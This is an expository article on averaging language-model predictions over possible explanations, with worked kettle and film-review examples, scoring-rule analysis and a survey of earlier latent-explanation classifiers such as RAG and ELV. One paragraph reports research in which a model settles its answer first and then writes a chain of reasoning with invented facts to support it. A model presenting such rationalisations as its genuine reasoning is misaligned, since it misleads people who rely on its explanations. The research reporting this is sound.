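# Predicting labels by averaging over possible explanations

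## An explanation as an unobserved variable

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". A classifier usually returns a probability for each label, and its users rely on those probabilities to decide which cases to automate and which to hand to a person. Language models can also classify text, and many write out some reasoning before giving a label. But the same model could have written different reasoning for the same text, which might have led to a different label. A prediction can therefore be based on the one explanation the model wrote, or on all the explanations it could have written, each weighted by its probability.

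Weighting all the possible explanations means treating the explanation as a latent variable, a quantity in a probabilistic model that is not observed in the data. A small example is enough to introduce the mathematics.

### One message, three explanations

Suppose a shop labels each customer message "complaint" or "other", and a customer writes, "The kettle came today, two weeks after the wedding." The message is the input, x, and its label is y. An explanation, z, is a text that gives reasons for a label. Perhaps the kettle was a wedding present and arrived too late. Perhaps the customer is only confirming the delivery and mentions the wedding as news. Or the couple may already have another kettle and the customer wants to return this one, which some shops would label a complaint and others would not.

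The numbers below are invented, and they assume that no fourth explanation is possible.

| Explanation | Its probability, given the message | Probability of "complaint", given the message and the explanation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late wedding present | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Friendly confirmation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wants to return it | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The first column of numbers is the prior over explanations, p(z|x). The bar means "given", which makes this a conditional probability, and "prior" means that it holds before anyone knows the label. The next column is p(y|x,z), the probability of the label once both the message and the explanation are in hand. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability p(y,z|x), the probability that this explanation and this label occur together. To marginalise is to add up the joint probability over all values of z, so that the result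 no longer depends on any one of them:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

For the kettle, the marginal prediction is the sum 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.60. A classifier that had written only the wedding-present explanation would have put the probability of a complaint at 0.90.

We can also use the same table to update the probabilities of the explanations once the label is known. If an employee reads the message and files it as a complaint, we apply Bayes' rule by dividing each product by the total. This gives the posterior over explanations, p(z|x,y), which is 0.75 for the late present, 0.10 for the friendly confirmation and 0.15 for the return.

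*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) wrote a language model's answer as this sum. The model first samples a latent "rationale", meaning an explanation, and then predicts the answer. A few months later, *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) generalised the idea to cascades, which are probabilistic programs whose variables are strings of text and whose conditional probabilities come from a language model. Chain of thought, an explanation that a model writes before its answer, is a simple case with three variables: a question, a thought and an answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) states that "chain-of-thought methods are probabilistic latent-variable models". It treats explanations as a missing column in a data set of questions and answers, and its training algorithm, TRICE, builds on statistical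 methods for learning from incomplete data.

### How a language model supplies the two factors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the text so far. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reasoning model gives both factors. The model receives the input followed by a marker that opens its thinking section, and the probability of what it writes up to the closing marker is p(z|x). It then continues from the input, the finished chain and a marker that opens the answer, and the probabilities it then assigns to possible answers are p(y|x,z).

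When each label is a single token, the model's next-token scores already contain the label distribution. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) handles longer labels, such as the bank-query labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which begin alike. Its method arranges the labels as a tree in which each path from root to leaf spells one label, and runs the model along the branches to get each label's probability.

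The same model can also give a direct answer, a label distribution with no explanation written first. Papers often write this as p(y|x) too, which can be confusing. Zhou and colleagues use a separate symbol for the marginal prediction, because the direct answer does not sum over any chains and the two can easily differ. Scientist AI, proposed by the non-profit LawZero and described in *Latent Coherence* (2026), can either answer a query directly or average over explanations from a separate component. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model think about some 135,000 questions and recorded its probabilities for the candidate answers afterwards. They then trained a fast classifier on the direct distribution where the model's direct answer was at least 80% confident, and on the plain average of the direct and post-thinking distributions elsewhere. Blending these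 two distributions produces softer probabilities, as averaging over explanations does, but it is a different operation.

### A sum over more texts than anyone can list

The sum takes a few seconds with three explanations, but it is infeasible over all possible texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different texts of twenty tokens, and Zhou and colleagues note that a single chain from a reasoning model may contain thousands of tokens. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish with negligible probability, but the sensible ones and their paraphrases are still too many to enumerate.

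The posterior over explanations is even harder to work with. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) illustrates this with a film review. The input is "A deeply moving storyline", the explanation is that the review expresses personal feelings, and the label is "Subjective". Scoring this explanation and label together takes little compute, but turning the score into a posterior probability requires dividing by the same sum over all possible explanations, which is infeasible to compute. Sampling from the posterior is no easier, because the model generates text from left to right and has no simple way to choose a first word that will lead to a given label.

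What remains feasible is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces a sum over everything with an average over random samples. The model writes N explanations z_1 to z_N, each drawn independently from p(z|x), and the estimate is the mean of the label distributions that follow them:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i p(y|x,z_i)

The average needs no explicit weights, because more probable explanations turn up more often in the sample. The expected value of the estimate equals the marginal prediction for any N, and its typical error is proportional to 1/√N. For the kettle, the standard error is about 0.31 with one sample, 0.10 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. For a given N, the error depends only on how much the label distributions differ from one explanation to the next, not on the number of possible texts. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) averaged over ten samples in their experiments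 on small synthetic networks of variables, so that the remaining error would be mostly systematic rather than sampling noise. Self-consistency counts the final labels instead of averaging their probabilities, which gives a rougher estimate of the same quantity, and returns the most frequent answer.

The guarantee holds only if the samples come from p(z|x). Phan and colleagues sample at temperature 1 for most purposes, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes probable tokens even more probable, so the average converges to the marginal of a different, narrower distribution. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) draws N explanations from a trained model but normalises its estimate by the length of the text, so its scores are not plain Monte Carlo averages.

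Many systems stop at one explanation. In 2022 Dohan and colleagues described the most common practice as a search for the most probable thought, followed by approximating the whole sum "with this single value". This is the single-explanation assumption:

p(y|x) ≈ p(y|x,ẑ), where ẑ is one sampled or most probable explanation

In effect, it replaces the prior with a distribution that puts all its weight on ẑ. Coincidences aside, the two sides are equal only if the model would always write ẑ, or if every explanation it might write leads to the same label distribution.

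A model that samples one chain, and then samples one label from the distribution after it, produces labels with the right frequencies. Over many runs, it would call the kettle message a complaint 60% of the time. Someone makes the assumption when they report the 0.90 from a single run as the model's probability of a complaint. Phan and colleagues work with an extreme version in which the chain fully determines the answer, so p(y|x,z) is always 0 or 1. They think this suits question answering, since a good rationale should leave no doubt about its conclusion. But then every run looks certain, and all the model's uncertainty is about which chain it writes.

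### Observed, sampled and after-the-fact explanations

Whether a prediction should condition on one explanation depends on where that explanation came from. Suppose the customer sends a second message saying that the kettle was meant as the wedding present and came too late to give. The explanation is now observed. It came from outside the model and is evidence, like the first message. The prediction should condition on it and be 0.90. An average that still gave weight to the friendly confirmation would ignore what the customer said.

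An explanation that the model sampled from x alone has a different status, even if the words are the same. Its only input was the message, so once the message is known, the sampled text carries no further information about the true label. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states as the rule that no processing of a variable, deterministic or random, can increase the information it carries about another. The notation hides this because z and y are strongly linked in the model's own joint distribution, since the model tends to write labels that fit its explanations. That link is a fact about the model's output and adds no information about the customer.

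*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting mistake self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is, so the box the expert opens always contains it. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and concludes that the box certainly contains the prize. The correct probability is still one half. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which doesn't change beliefs about hidden facts, and to update only on observations from outside the model.

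The kettle fits this pattern. Once the model has written that the present came too late, it continues as if the customer had said so and gives 0.90. Given the numbers in the table, the evidence still supports 0.60. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a related effect in models that answer questions about images. After a model wrote out a chain of reasoning, the probability of its answer increasingly reflected agreement with the chain rather than the chance of being correct. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches. The model answered 3 with or without reasoning, but its confidence in that answer rose as the chain converged on it.

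A sampled explanation adds no evidence, but the added computation can help a model that fails to use all the evidence it already has. Prystawski and colleagues note that people, too, improve their inferences by reasoning, without new data from the world. The data processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create usable information for a reader with limited power. They cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and no human data.

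The danger of conditioning on such an explanation probably depends on its content. If a chain correctly multiplies two numbers from the input, the result follows from the input, and relying on it is harmless. If the chain adds a wedding present that the customer never mentioned, that detail is a guess about a hidden fact. This fits a remark by Ortega and colleagues that, in their own setting, the delusion does less damage when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor. Real chains often mix derivation with guesswork, and the text may not show which parts are which.

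The remaining case is an explanation written after the label. The writer already has y and looks for reasons that fit it, which amounts to drawing from something like the posterior p(z|x,y). Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, called this rationalization, as opposed to reasoning from the question alone. These explanations are useful for training. When a model fails a question, Zelikman and colleagues show it the correct answer, ask for a rationale, and train on that rationale as if the model had found it unaided. But these explanations are circular as support for a prediction, because the reasons were chosen to fit the label.

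The circularity can inflate results when human explanations serve as inputs. For *e-SNLI*, a 2018 data set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues showed annotators the correct label and asked them to justify it. A network that read only these justifications recovered the label 96.83% of the time. When a model had to write the explanation from the sentences alone, and a classifier then saw only that explanation, accuracy was at best 81.71%, slightly below the 83.96% of a network that predicted the label first and explained it afterwards. Rajani and colleagues found a similar gap on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their classifier scored 63.8% with no explanations and 72.6% with explanations that a second model had generated without seeing the answer. With human explanations at test time it reached 89.8%, but the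 people who wrote them had seen the answer, and the group itself called the comparison unfair. (The gain to 72.6% is not pure computation either, since the second model brought knowledge of its own.)

An explanation can come before the answer on the page and still be made to fit it, so the order of the text does not show which case applies. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a 2026 study of language models, read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any of its chain. Pushing the activations along the direction used to read the answer changed the answer. The chain that followed sometimes contained invented facts that supported the new answer, or reached it from premises that did not imply it. When the answer is set before the chain begins, a hundred sampled chains may agree for that reason alone, and their agreement is then weak evidence that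 many independent reasons support the answer.

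## What one explanation costs a prediction

A film review ends with the line "You will not forget this film", and a classifier has to decide whether the reviewer recommends the film. The line may be praise, a joke about how bad the film was, or a sign that it was so disturbing that the reviewer would like to forget it. With only three explanations, we can list every case, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) does for latent variables with few possible values. This table uses invented numbers.

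| Explanation | Its probability | Probability of "yes" given the explanation | Joint with "yes" | Joint with "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Too disturbing | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| A joke about a bad film | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The most probable explanation is praise, and after writing it, a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90. But the marginal probability of "yes", averaged over the possible explanations, is only 0.48, so the most probable label is "no".

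### The likeliest explanation and the likeliest label

The two answers come from different calculations. One picks the most probable explanation and then the best label for it. The other adds up the joint probabilities for each label and picks the label with the largest total:

ŷ = argmax_y p(y|x,ẑ), where ẑ = argmax_z p(z|x)

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

(Here argmax means "the value that maximizes what follows".) Picking the most probable pair of explanation and label doesn't help either. The largest joint probability in the table is 0.36, for praise and "yes", but the three smaller joint probabilities for "no" add up to more than the total for "yes". *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes the same effect in reasoning models, where an answer can be very probable because many chains of reasoning support it, even though no single chain dominates. If one pair has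 a joint probability above one half, its label must also have the largest total, because less than one half is left for all the other labels.

The most probable explanation also depends on how finely someone divides the explanations. "Too disturbing" and "a joke about a bad film" could both count as "memorable for a bad reason". That merged explanation has probability 0.60, which makes it the most probable one. The single-explanation prediction then flips to "no", even though the review is the same and the marginal is still 0.48.

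This is a serious problem for language models, which assign a separate probability to every paraphrase. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) found that a translation model's most likely outputs have so little probability that the top one is essentially arbitrary. Chains of thought are usually much longer than translated sentences, so the most likely chain is probably at least as arbitrary.

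Researchers encountered this gap long before language models wrote explanations. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) traces the term "most probable explanation" to Judea Pearl's 1988 work, where it means the complete state of the world that is most probable given the evidence. In *Data-Oriented Language Processing* (Bod and Scha, 1996), the hidden variable is a derivation, one way of assembling a sentence's grammatical tree from fragments of earlier trees. Many derivations can produce the same tree, and the tree's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its derivations. For "Mary likes Susan", three of these derivations have probabilities of 1/320, 1/160 and 1/1280. On 100 test sentences, the tree with the highest estimated total exactly matched the human analysis in 64% of cases, compared with 46% for the tree from the single most probable derivation.

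Machine translation had the same problem. In the system used in *Variational Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Li, Eisner and Khudanpur, 2009), each output sentence had about 115 derivations on average. Most systems scored a sentence by its best derivation alone, because finding the sentence with the highest total over all its derivations is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known. Li and colleagues' approximation took all the derivations into account and translated better. The total for any one translation was easy to compute, but the number of possible translations made the search difficult. A text classifier compares only a few labels, so it avoids that search. Its difficulty is the number of explanations, which sampling handles fairly well.

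### Scoring a probability

Suppose that 48% of the reviewers who end on this line recommend the film. Predicting "yes" instead of "no" then lowers accuracy only from 52% to 48%. The probability of 0.90 is more harmful, because a user who accepts every prediction above 0.85 without checking it would accept this "yes", which is wrong 52% of the time.

To measure this damage we need a scoring rule, a function that turns a predicted probability and an outcome into a number. Some obvious choices work badly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a weather forecaster whose payment equals the probability she gave to what actually happened. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected payment is 0.54 if she reports these probabilities honestly but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun, so she earns more on average by exaggerating.

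A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory and gives two standard examples, log loss and squared error, where lower scores are better. Log loss is −ln p(y), measured in nats, where p(y) is the probability given to the correct label. Squared error, or the Brier score, is (p − y)², where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

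The marginal prediction has an expected log loss of −0.48 ln 0.48 − 0.52 ln 0.52, or about 0.69 nats. A model that samples one explanation reports 0.90 with probability 0.40 and 0.20 with probability 0.60. The true rate is 0.48 in either case, because the model's explanation doesn't affect what the reviewer meant. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its training objective, where the outcome does not depend on the sampled explanation, given the question.

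| Prediction | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, 0.48 | 0.692 | 0.250 |
| One sampled explanation, 0.90 or 0.20 | 1.032 | 0.367 |
| Most probable explanation, always 0.90 | 1.248 | 0.426 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The marginal barely beats a constant 0.50, which is reasonable for such an ambiguous line. Both single-explanation predictions are much worse than admitting ignorance.

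### Where the extra loss comes from

For squared error, a short derivation gives the exact cost. Write p_z for the probability of "yes" after explanation z, and p̄ for the marginal. Then p_z − y is the sum of (p_z − p̄) and (p̄ − y). Square this sum and average it over the explanations. The cross term disappears, because the deviations from p̄ average to zero, which leaves:

Σ_z p(z|x) (p_z − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Σ_z p(z|x) (p_z − p̄)²

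The left side is the expected error of one sampled explanation. The right side is the error of the marginal plus the variance of the label probability across explanations. In the film example, the variance is 0.40 × 0.42² + 0.60 × 0.28² = 0.118, which matches the gap between 0.367 and 0.250 apart from rounding. With more than two labels, the equation holds for each label's probability, and the variances add up. This result is known as the ambiguity decomposition in earlier work on combining neural networks. Gao and colleagues apply it to sampled explanations.

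The equation holds for "yes" and "no" separately, so it holds whatever the true rate is. The extra squared error from using one sampled explanation can therefore be estimated without correct labels, by sampling several explanations for each text and measuring how much the label probabilities vary. Averaging over N independent samples divides the extra error by N, so two explanations remove half of it and ten remove nine tenths.

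For log loss, the corresponding result is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards and a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. The log of an average is therefore at least the average of the logs:

ln Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z) ≥ Σ_z p(z|x) ln p(y|x,z)

If the reviewer does recommend the film, the left side is −0.73 and the right side −1.01. If not, they are −0.65 and −1.05. The marginal has the smaller loss in both cases. The two sides are equal only when every explanation the model might write gives the correct label the same probability. (Some training methods use the right side as a lower bound on the left.)

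Log loss penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. In the extreme case that Phan and colleagues use, the explanation determines the label, so the three explanations would give "yes" probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. About half the time, a sampled explanation would give the correct label a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite. Averaging over the explanations would give "yes" a probability of 0.40, with an expected log loss of 0.71 nats.

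This guarantee does not extend to accuracy, because a predicted label changes abruptly when a probability crosses one half. If a particular reviewer does recommend the film, the marginal prediction of "no" is wrong every time, while a model that samples one explanation correctly predicts "yes" in 40% of its runs.

### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Software for language models often returns log-probabilities, and it is tempting to average those directly. After conversion back to probabilities and rescaling so that they sum to one, the result is a logarithmic pool, which behaves like a geometric mean. The plain average of probabilities is a linear pool. With weights w_i, the two formulas are:

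linear: p(y) = Σ_i w_i p_i(y)

logarithmic: p(y) = c Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i), where c makes the probabilities sum to one

For the film review, the logarithmic pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, so it predicts a different label from the marginal. Probabilities near 0 or 1 affect a logarithmic pool more than a plain average. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, which pool to about 0.03. Their plain average is 0.25.

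Logarithmic pooling has good uses. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist with three equally trusted weather models that give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hurricane hit. Linear pooling gives 35% and logarithmic pooling about 31%. They show that linear pooling gives the best guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random when forecasts are judged by the squared score, and that logarithmic pooling does so under the log score.

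Being judged by log loss is no reason for a classifier to pool its explanations logarithmically. Together, p(z|x) and p(y|x,z) define a joint probability model of explanations and labels, which the meteorologist lacks for the experts and the hurricane. That model determines a single marginal distribution for y. If the model is right, this marginal has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, including log loss.

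In this example, the two kinds of pooling have almost the same loss, 0.692 and 0.694 nats, although they predict different labels. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) helps to explain why. It splits the expected loss under any strictly proper score into unavoidable noise, variance between predictions, and bias. For log loss, the bias is the distance between the true distribution and the logarithmic pool. The loss for one sampled explanation is 1.032 nats, which consists of 0.692 of noise, 0.338 of variance and 0.002 of bias. Almost all of the avoidable loss therefore comes from disagreement between explanations, and either kind of pooling removes that part.

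### When one explanation is enough

The variance is zero when every explanation the model might write leads to the same label distribution, even if the explanations differ completely in content. If all three readings of the review gave "yes" a probability of 0.90, the marginal would also be 0.90, and writing one explanation would add no squared error. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, the extra squared error is only 0.0024. If the explanations agree only on the most likely label, using one of them doesn't change accuracy, but its probabilities can still differ from the marginal.

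Training can bring a model closer to this condition. Gao and colleagues sample four explanations for each training question and score the label distribution after each one separately. They don't score the average distribution because the variance term would let a model improve its score by making its explanations disagree, which doesn't help a system that will write only one explanation.

They compared the two objectives on two small Qwen3 models and two tasks. Separate scoring gave a lower squared error for single explanations in three of the four combinations, and training on the average produced more disagreement in all four. Surprisingly, separate scoring also gave the better average in all four. In another experiment, on sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people, separate scoring made the distributions predicted after different explanations nearly identical and brought them closer to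 the human label distribution. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and wrote short explanations, so the result may not carry over to large reasoning models. But it suggests that some of the variance comes from a flaw in training, and that averaging is not the only way to remove it.

Conditioning on one explanation is right when that explanation was observed. Suppose the reviewer's next sentence shows which of the three readings is correct, and the probabilities in the table are accurate. Using the revealed explanation gives an expected squared error of 0.40 × 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.132, compared with 0.250 for the marginal. The improvement is 0.118, the same variance as before, but now it counts in favour of the single explanation. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) calls this term resolution and notes that a larger variance means a better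 score. (Under log loss the two amounts differ: an observed explanation saves 0.262 nats, and a sampled one costs 0.340.)

### What averaging cannot repair

So far the true rate has been equal to the marginal. This assumes that p(z|x) matches how often each explanation is the right one, and that p(y|x,z) matches how often the label holds when that explanation is right.

Suppose the label probabilities are accurate but the model gives too much probability to the first explanation, assigning the three explanations 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The marginal prediction rises to 0.69 while the true rate stays at 0.48. Its expected squared error is 0.294 and its log loss is 0.787, both worse than for a constant prediction of 0.50, and it favors the less likely label. Drawing more samples only brings the estimate closer to 0.69. Predicting from one sampled explanation would have an even higher expected squared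 error, 0.397, because it adds variance to the same bias.

Statisticians have long argued for averaging over models. The tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* warns that analysts who select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident. That method weights each model by its posterior probability, which reflects how well the model fits the data, whereas p(z|x) weights each explanation by how often a language model writes it. A familiar or easily worded explanation may therefore get a large weight without being likely to be true.

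Errors in p(y|x,z) do less harm when they point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the average. In the version with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, the individual predictions are off by 0.10 and 0.20, but the average of 0.40 is 0.08 from the true rate. Shared errors do not cancel, so if the probability of "yes" is 0.15 too low under every explanation, the average is also 0.15 too low.

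A well-chosen single explanation can also beat the average. Suppose the line is nearly always praise, with a true rate of 0.90. The most probable explanation then has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.266 for the averaged prediction and 0.384 for a randomly sampled explanation. The variance result guarantees only that the average beats a randomly sampled explanation. It gives no reason to expect the average to beat a direct answer, which doesn't depend on the model's explanations.

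## Text classifiers with latent explanations before large language models

Researchers built classifiers with latent explanations several years before language models could write a usable explanation on request. These explanations were often simple, such as words selected from the input or a passage from an encyclopedia. Designers differed on whether to predict from one explanation or sum over many.

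### Selecting words from the input

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted people to be able to check what a prediction was based on. Their explanation is a mask z, a list of zeros and ones that marks which words of the input x to keep. One network, the generator, gives each mask a probability p(z|x). A second network, the encoder, predicts the label from the kept words alone. The training data do not show which words to keep, so the mask is a latent variable.

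A text of 145 words, the average length in their data, has 2^145 possible masks, or about 4 × 10^43. The system therefore samples a few masks for each text, computes a cost for each, and adjusts both networks to lower the average. The cost of one mask is:

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The last two terms favor short explanations made of whole phrases.

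The test data were beer reviews in which drinkers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. To prevent this, the group trained on reviews where the ratings diverged. They then checked the masks on about 1,000 reviews in which each sentence was labeled with the aspect it described. For appearance, the masks kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of the kept words were in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which reads every word but weights some more heavily, reached 80.6%, and a simpler classifier based on single words and word pairs reached 38.3%. In a separate test on all the ratings, predictions from only a few words had an error close to that of a network that read the full text.

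During training, the method averages the losses from different explanations, not their predictions. By the decomposition for squared error, this penalizes differences between the masks' predictions, so it pushes the generator towards masks that all lead to the same prediction. Averaging losses suits a system that will show its user one explanation. Gao and colleagues made the same choice for written explanations a decade later.

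Sampling zeros and ones makes training noisy, because a small change in the generator may not change the sampled mask. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) used masks that gradients can flow through, and compared them with the earlier method on the same beer reviews. The new masks were more precise and gave a lower error when they kept little text. The difference shrank as they kept more, and a model that read the full text still had the lowest error.

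### Summing over retrieved documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, a system whose latent variable is one of 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia. A retriever turns the input and each passage into vectors and scores each passage by how well the vectors match, which gives p(z|x). A language model then predicts the output from the input and one passage.

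RAG keeps only the K passages with the highest scores, with K set to 5 or 10 in training, and adds up the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_{z in top K} p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

This sum is short enough to compute term by term, without sampling. It is approximate because it ignores every passage outside the top K. Computing it takes one run of the language model per passage, and Kim and colleagues describe the same requirement for other neural models with a small set of latent values. For classification, the output is a single token naming the label, so the formula directly gives the marginal prediction over the retrieved passages.

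Lewis and colleagues trained the system on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the correct output after this sum. Nobody had to mark the right passage for each training example, because the correct output already shows which passages were useful. If the probabilities of the K passages sum to one, the gradient for each passage's retrieval score is a simple difference:

p(z|x,y) − p(z|x)

Training raises the score of a passage whose posterior probability exceeds its prior probability, and lowers the others. In the kettle example, the label "complaint" raised the probability of the passage about the late wedding present from 0.50 to 0.75, so the posterior minus the prior would be +0.25. The difference would be −0.20 for the friendly confirmation and −0.05 for the return.

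On FEVER, a data set of claims that Wikipedia supports, refutes or does not settle, RAG labeled 72.5% correctly, compared with 64.0% for a similar language model without retrieval. The best specialized system reached 76.8%, but it was trained on examples of the right evidence. Most of RAG's gain probably comes from reading Wikipedia rather than from averaging. A better argument for averaging is that a system relying only on the top passage would often read the wrong article. For only 71% of claims did the top passage come from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, while for 90% at least one of the top ten passages did.

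*Efficient Retrieval Augmented Generation from Unstructured Knowledge for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2021) dropped an earlier design that selected one piece of text before answering, because any mistake in the selection carried over into the answer. The new version summed over the top n pieces and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

Unlike sampled explanations, retrieved documents come from outside the model and can contain real evidence, so a model may read them all at once. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes how a 2021 system called FiD did this instead of summing over them one at a time. Reading the documents together lets the model combine facts from different documents, which a sum over single documents doesn't allow. Joint reading has since become the standard method, although *BERAG* (2026) returns to summing over single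 documents, with weights that it updates by Bayes' rule.

### ELV and explanations in plain language

*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020) applied the idea to explanations written as sentences. Its method, ELV, classifies the relation between two things named in a sentence, or the sentiment towards a particular term in a review. A typical explanation is that the word "best" directly precedes the term. People had written explanations for very few of the examples. In TACRED, a data set of relations, 139 examples had explanations and 106,046 did not.

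ELV aims to maximize the marginal likelihood, but the sum over all possible sentences is infeasible. It therefore maximizes a lower bound, using a second distribution q(z|x,y) that proposes explanations after seeing the label:

ln p(y|x) ≥ Σ_z q(z|x,y) ln p(y|x,z) − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x))

The first term rewards explanations from which the classifier can predict the correct label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as q moves away from the prior. The bound is exact when q is the posterior over explanations. The kettle message, filed as a complaint, has a marginal log-likelihood of ln 0.60 = −0.511, and three choices of q give these bounds:

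| Choice of q | First term | Divergence from the prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | −0.695 | 0 | −0.695 |
| The posterior | −0.360 | 0.151 | −0.511 |
| Only the late wedding present | −0.105 | 0.693 | −0.799 |

Putting all the probability on the late-present explanation gives the best first term, because that explanation makes a complaint very likely. But the divergence more than cancels this gain, because the model would generate that explanation only half the time.

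ELV raises the bound with a version of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the classifier fixed and trains a language model to write explanations from a sentence and its correct label, so that q approaches the posterior. The human explanations serve as examples, and the classifier helps identify which generated explanations are good. The M-step holds this generator fixed and trains the classifier to predict labels from sentences and explanations.

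At test time there is no label, so the classifier cannot use q and needs explanations from p(z|x). ELV retrieves 10 explanations that belong to similar sentences rather than generating new ones from the sentence alone. The paper reports that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading.

ELV then combines each explanation with the new sentence, turns each pair into a vector using BERT (a pre-trained language network from 2018), averages the 10 vectors and predicts a label from the result. This only approximates the marginal prediction, which is the average of the label distributions predicted from each vector separately. If the final step is a single linear layer followed by the usual conversion to probabilities, averaging the vectors gives the logarithmic pool of the separate predictions rather than their plain average. ELV also gives every retrieved explanation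 the same weight, however well it fits the sentence.

The paper measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds.

| Data set | Task | BERT-base | ELV |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | Relations | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| SemEval | Relations | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| Restaurant | Sentiment | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Laptop | Sentiment | 72.4 | 75.2 |

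ELV can also learn from unlabeled text. It assigns provisional labels, generates explanations for them, retrains on both, and repeats. With few labeled examples, this beat BERT-base trained on its own provisional labels without explanations.

These gains are modest but consistent, and one test suggests that the content of the explanations matters. With 80% of the words in the explanations replaced by random ones, ELV did worse than BERT-base without any explanations, so extra text alone doesn't account for the improvement. But the test doesn't show that the classifier follows the reasoning in the explanations, because replacing the words also removed any useful keywords.

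The number of retrieved explanations also affects F1. On the Restaurant data, it was 77.3 with five explanations, 77.8 with ten and 75.1 with fifteen, the last slightly below BERT-base. Each additional explanation comes from a less similar sentence, so it is probably less relevant. This may be why F1 fell with fifteen, even though a Monte Carlo estimate should become more accurate with more samples.

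### Explanations that depend on the label

ELV's difficulty with p(z|x) affects any model that learns from explanations written with access to the label. During training, the generator can encode the label in the explanation, and the classifier can learn to rely on it. At test time the label is unavailable, so the explanation lacks this hint or, worse, a wrong guess about the label produces a confident explanation for the wrong answer. The divergence term is meant to prevent this by keeping q close to what the model would write without the label, but this penalty is hard to apply when the prior is a retriever, which assigns no probability to newly written text.

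Retrieval avoids the most direct form of the problem because the classifier never reads an explanation based on the label of the sentence it is classifying. But the retrieved explanations depend on the labels of their own sentences, so the classifier could be using the explanations to copy the labels of similar examples.

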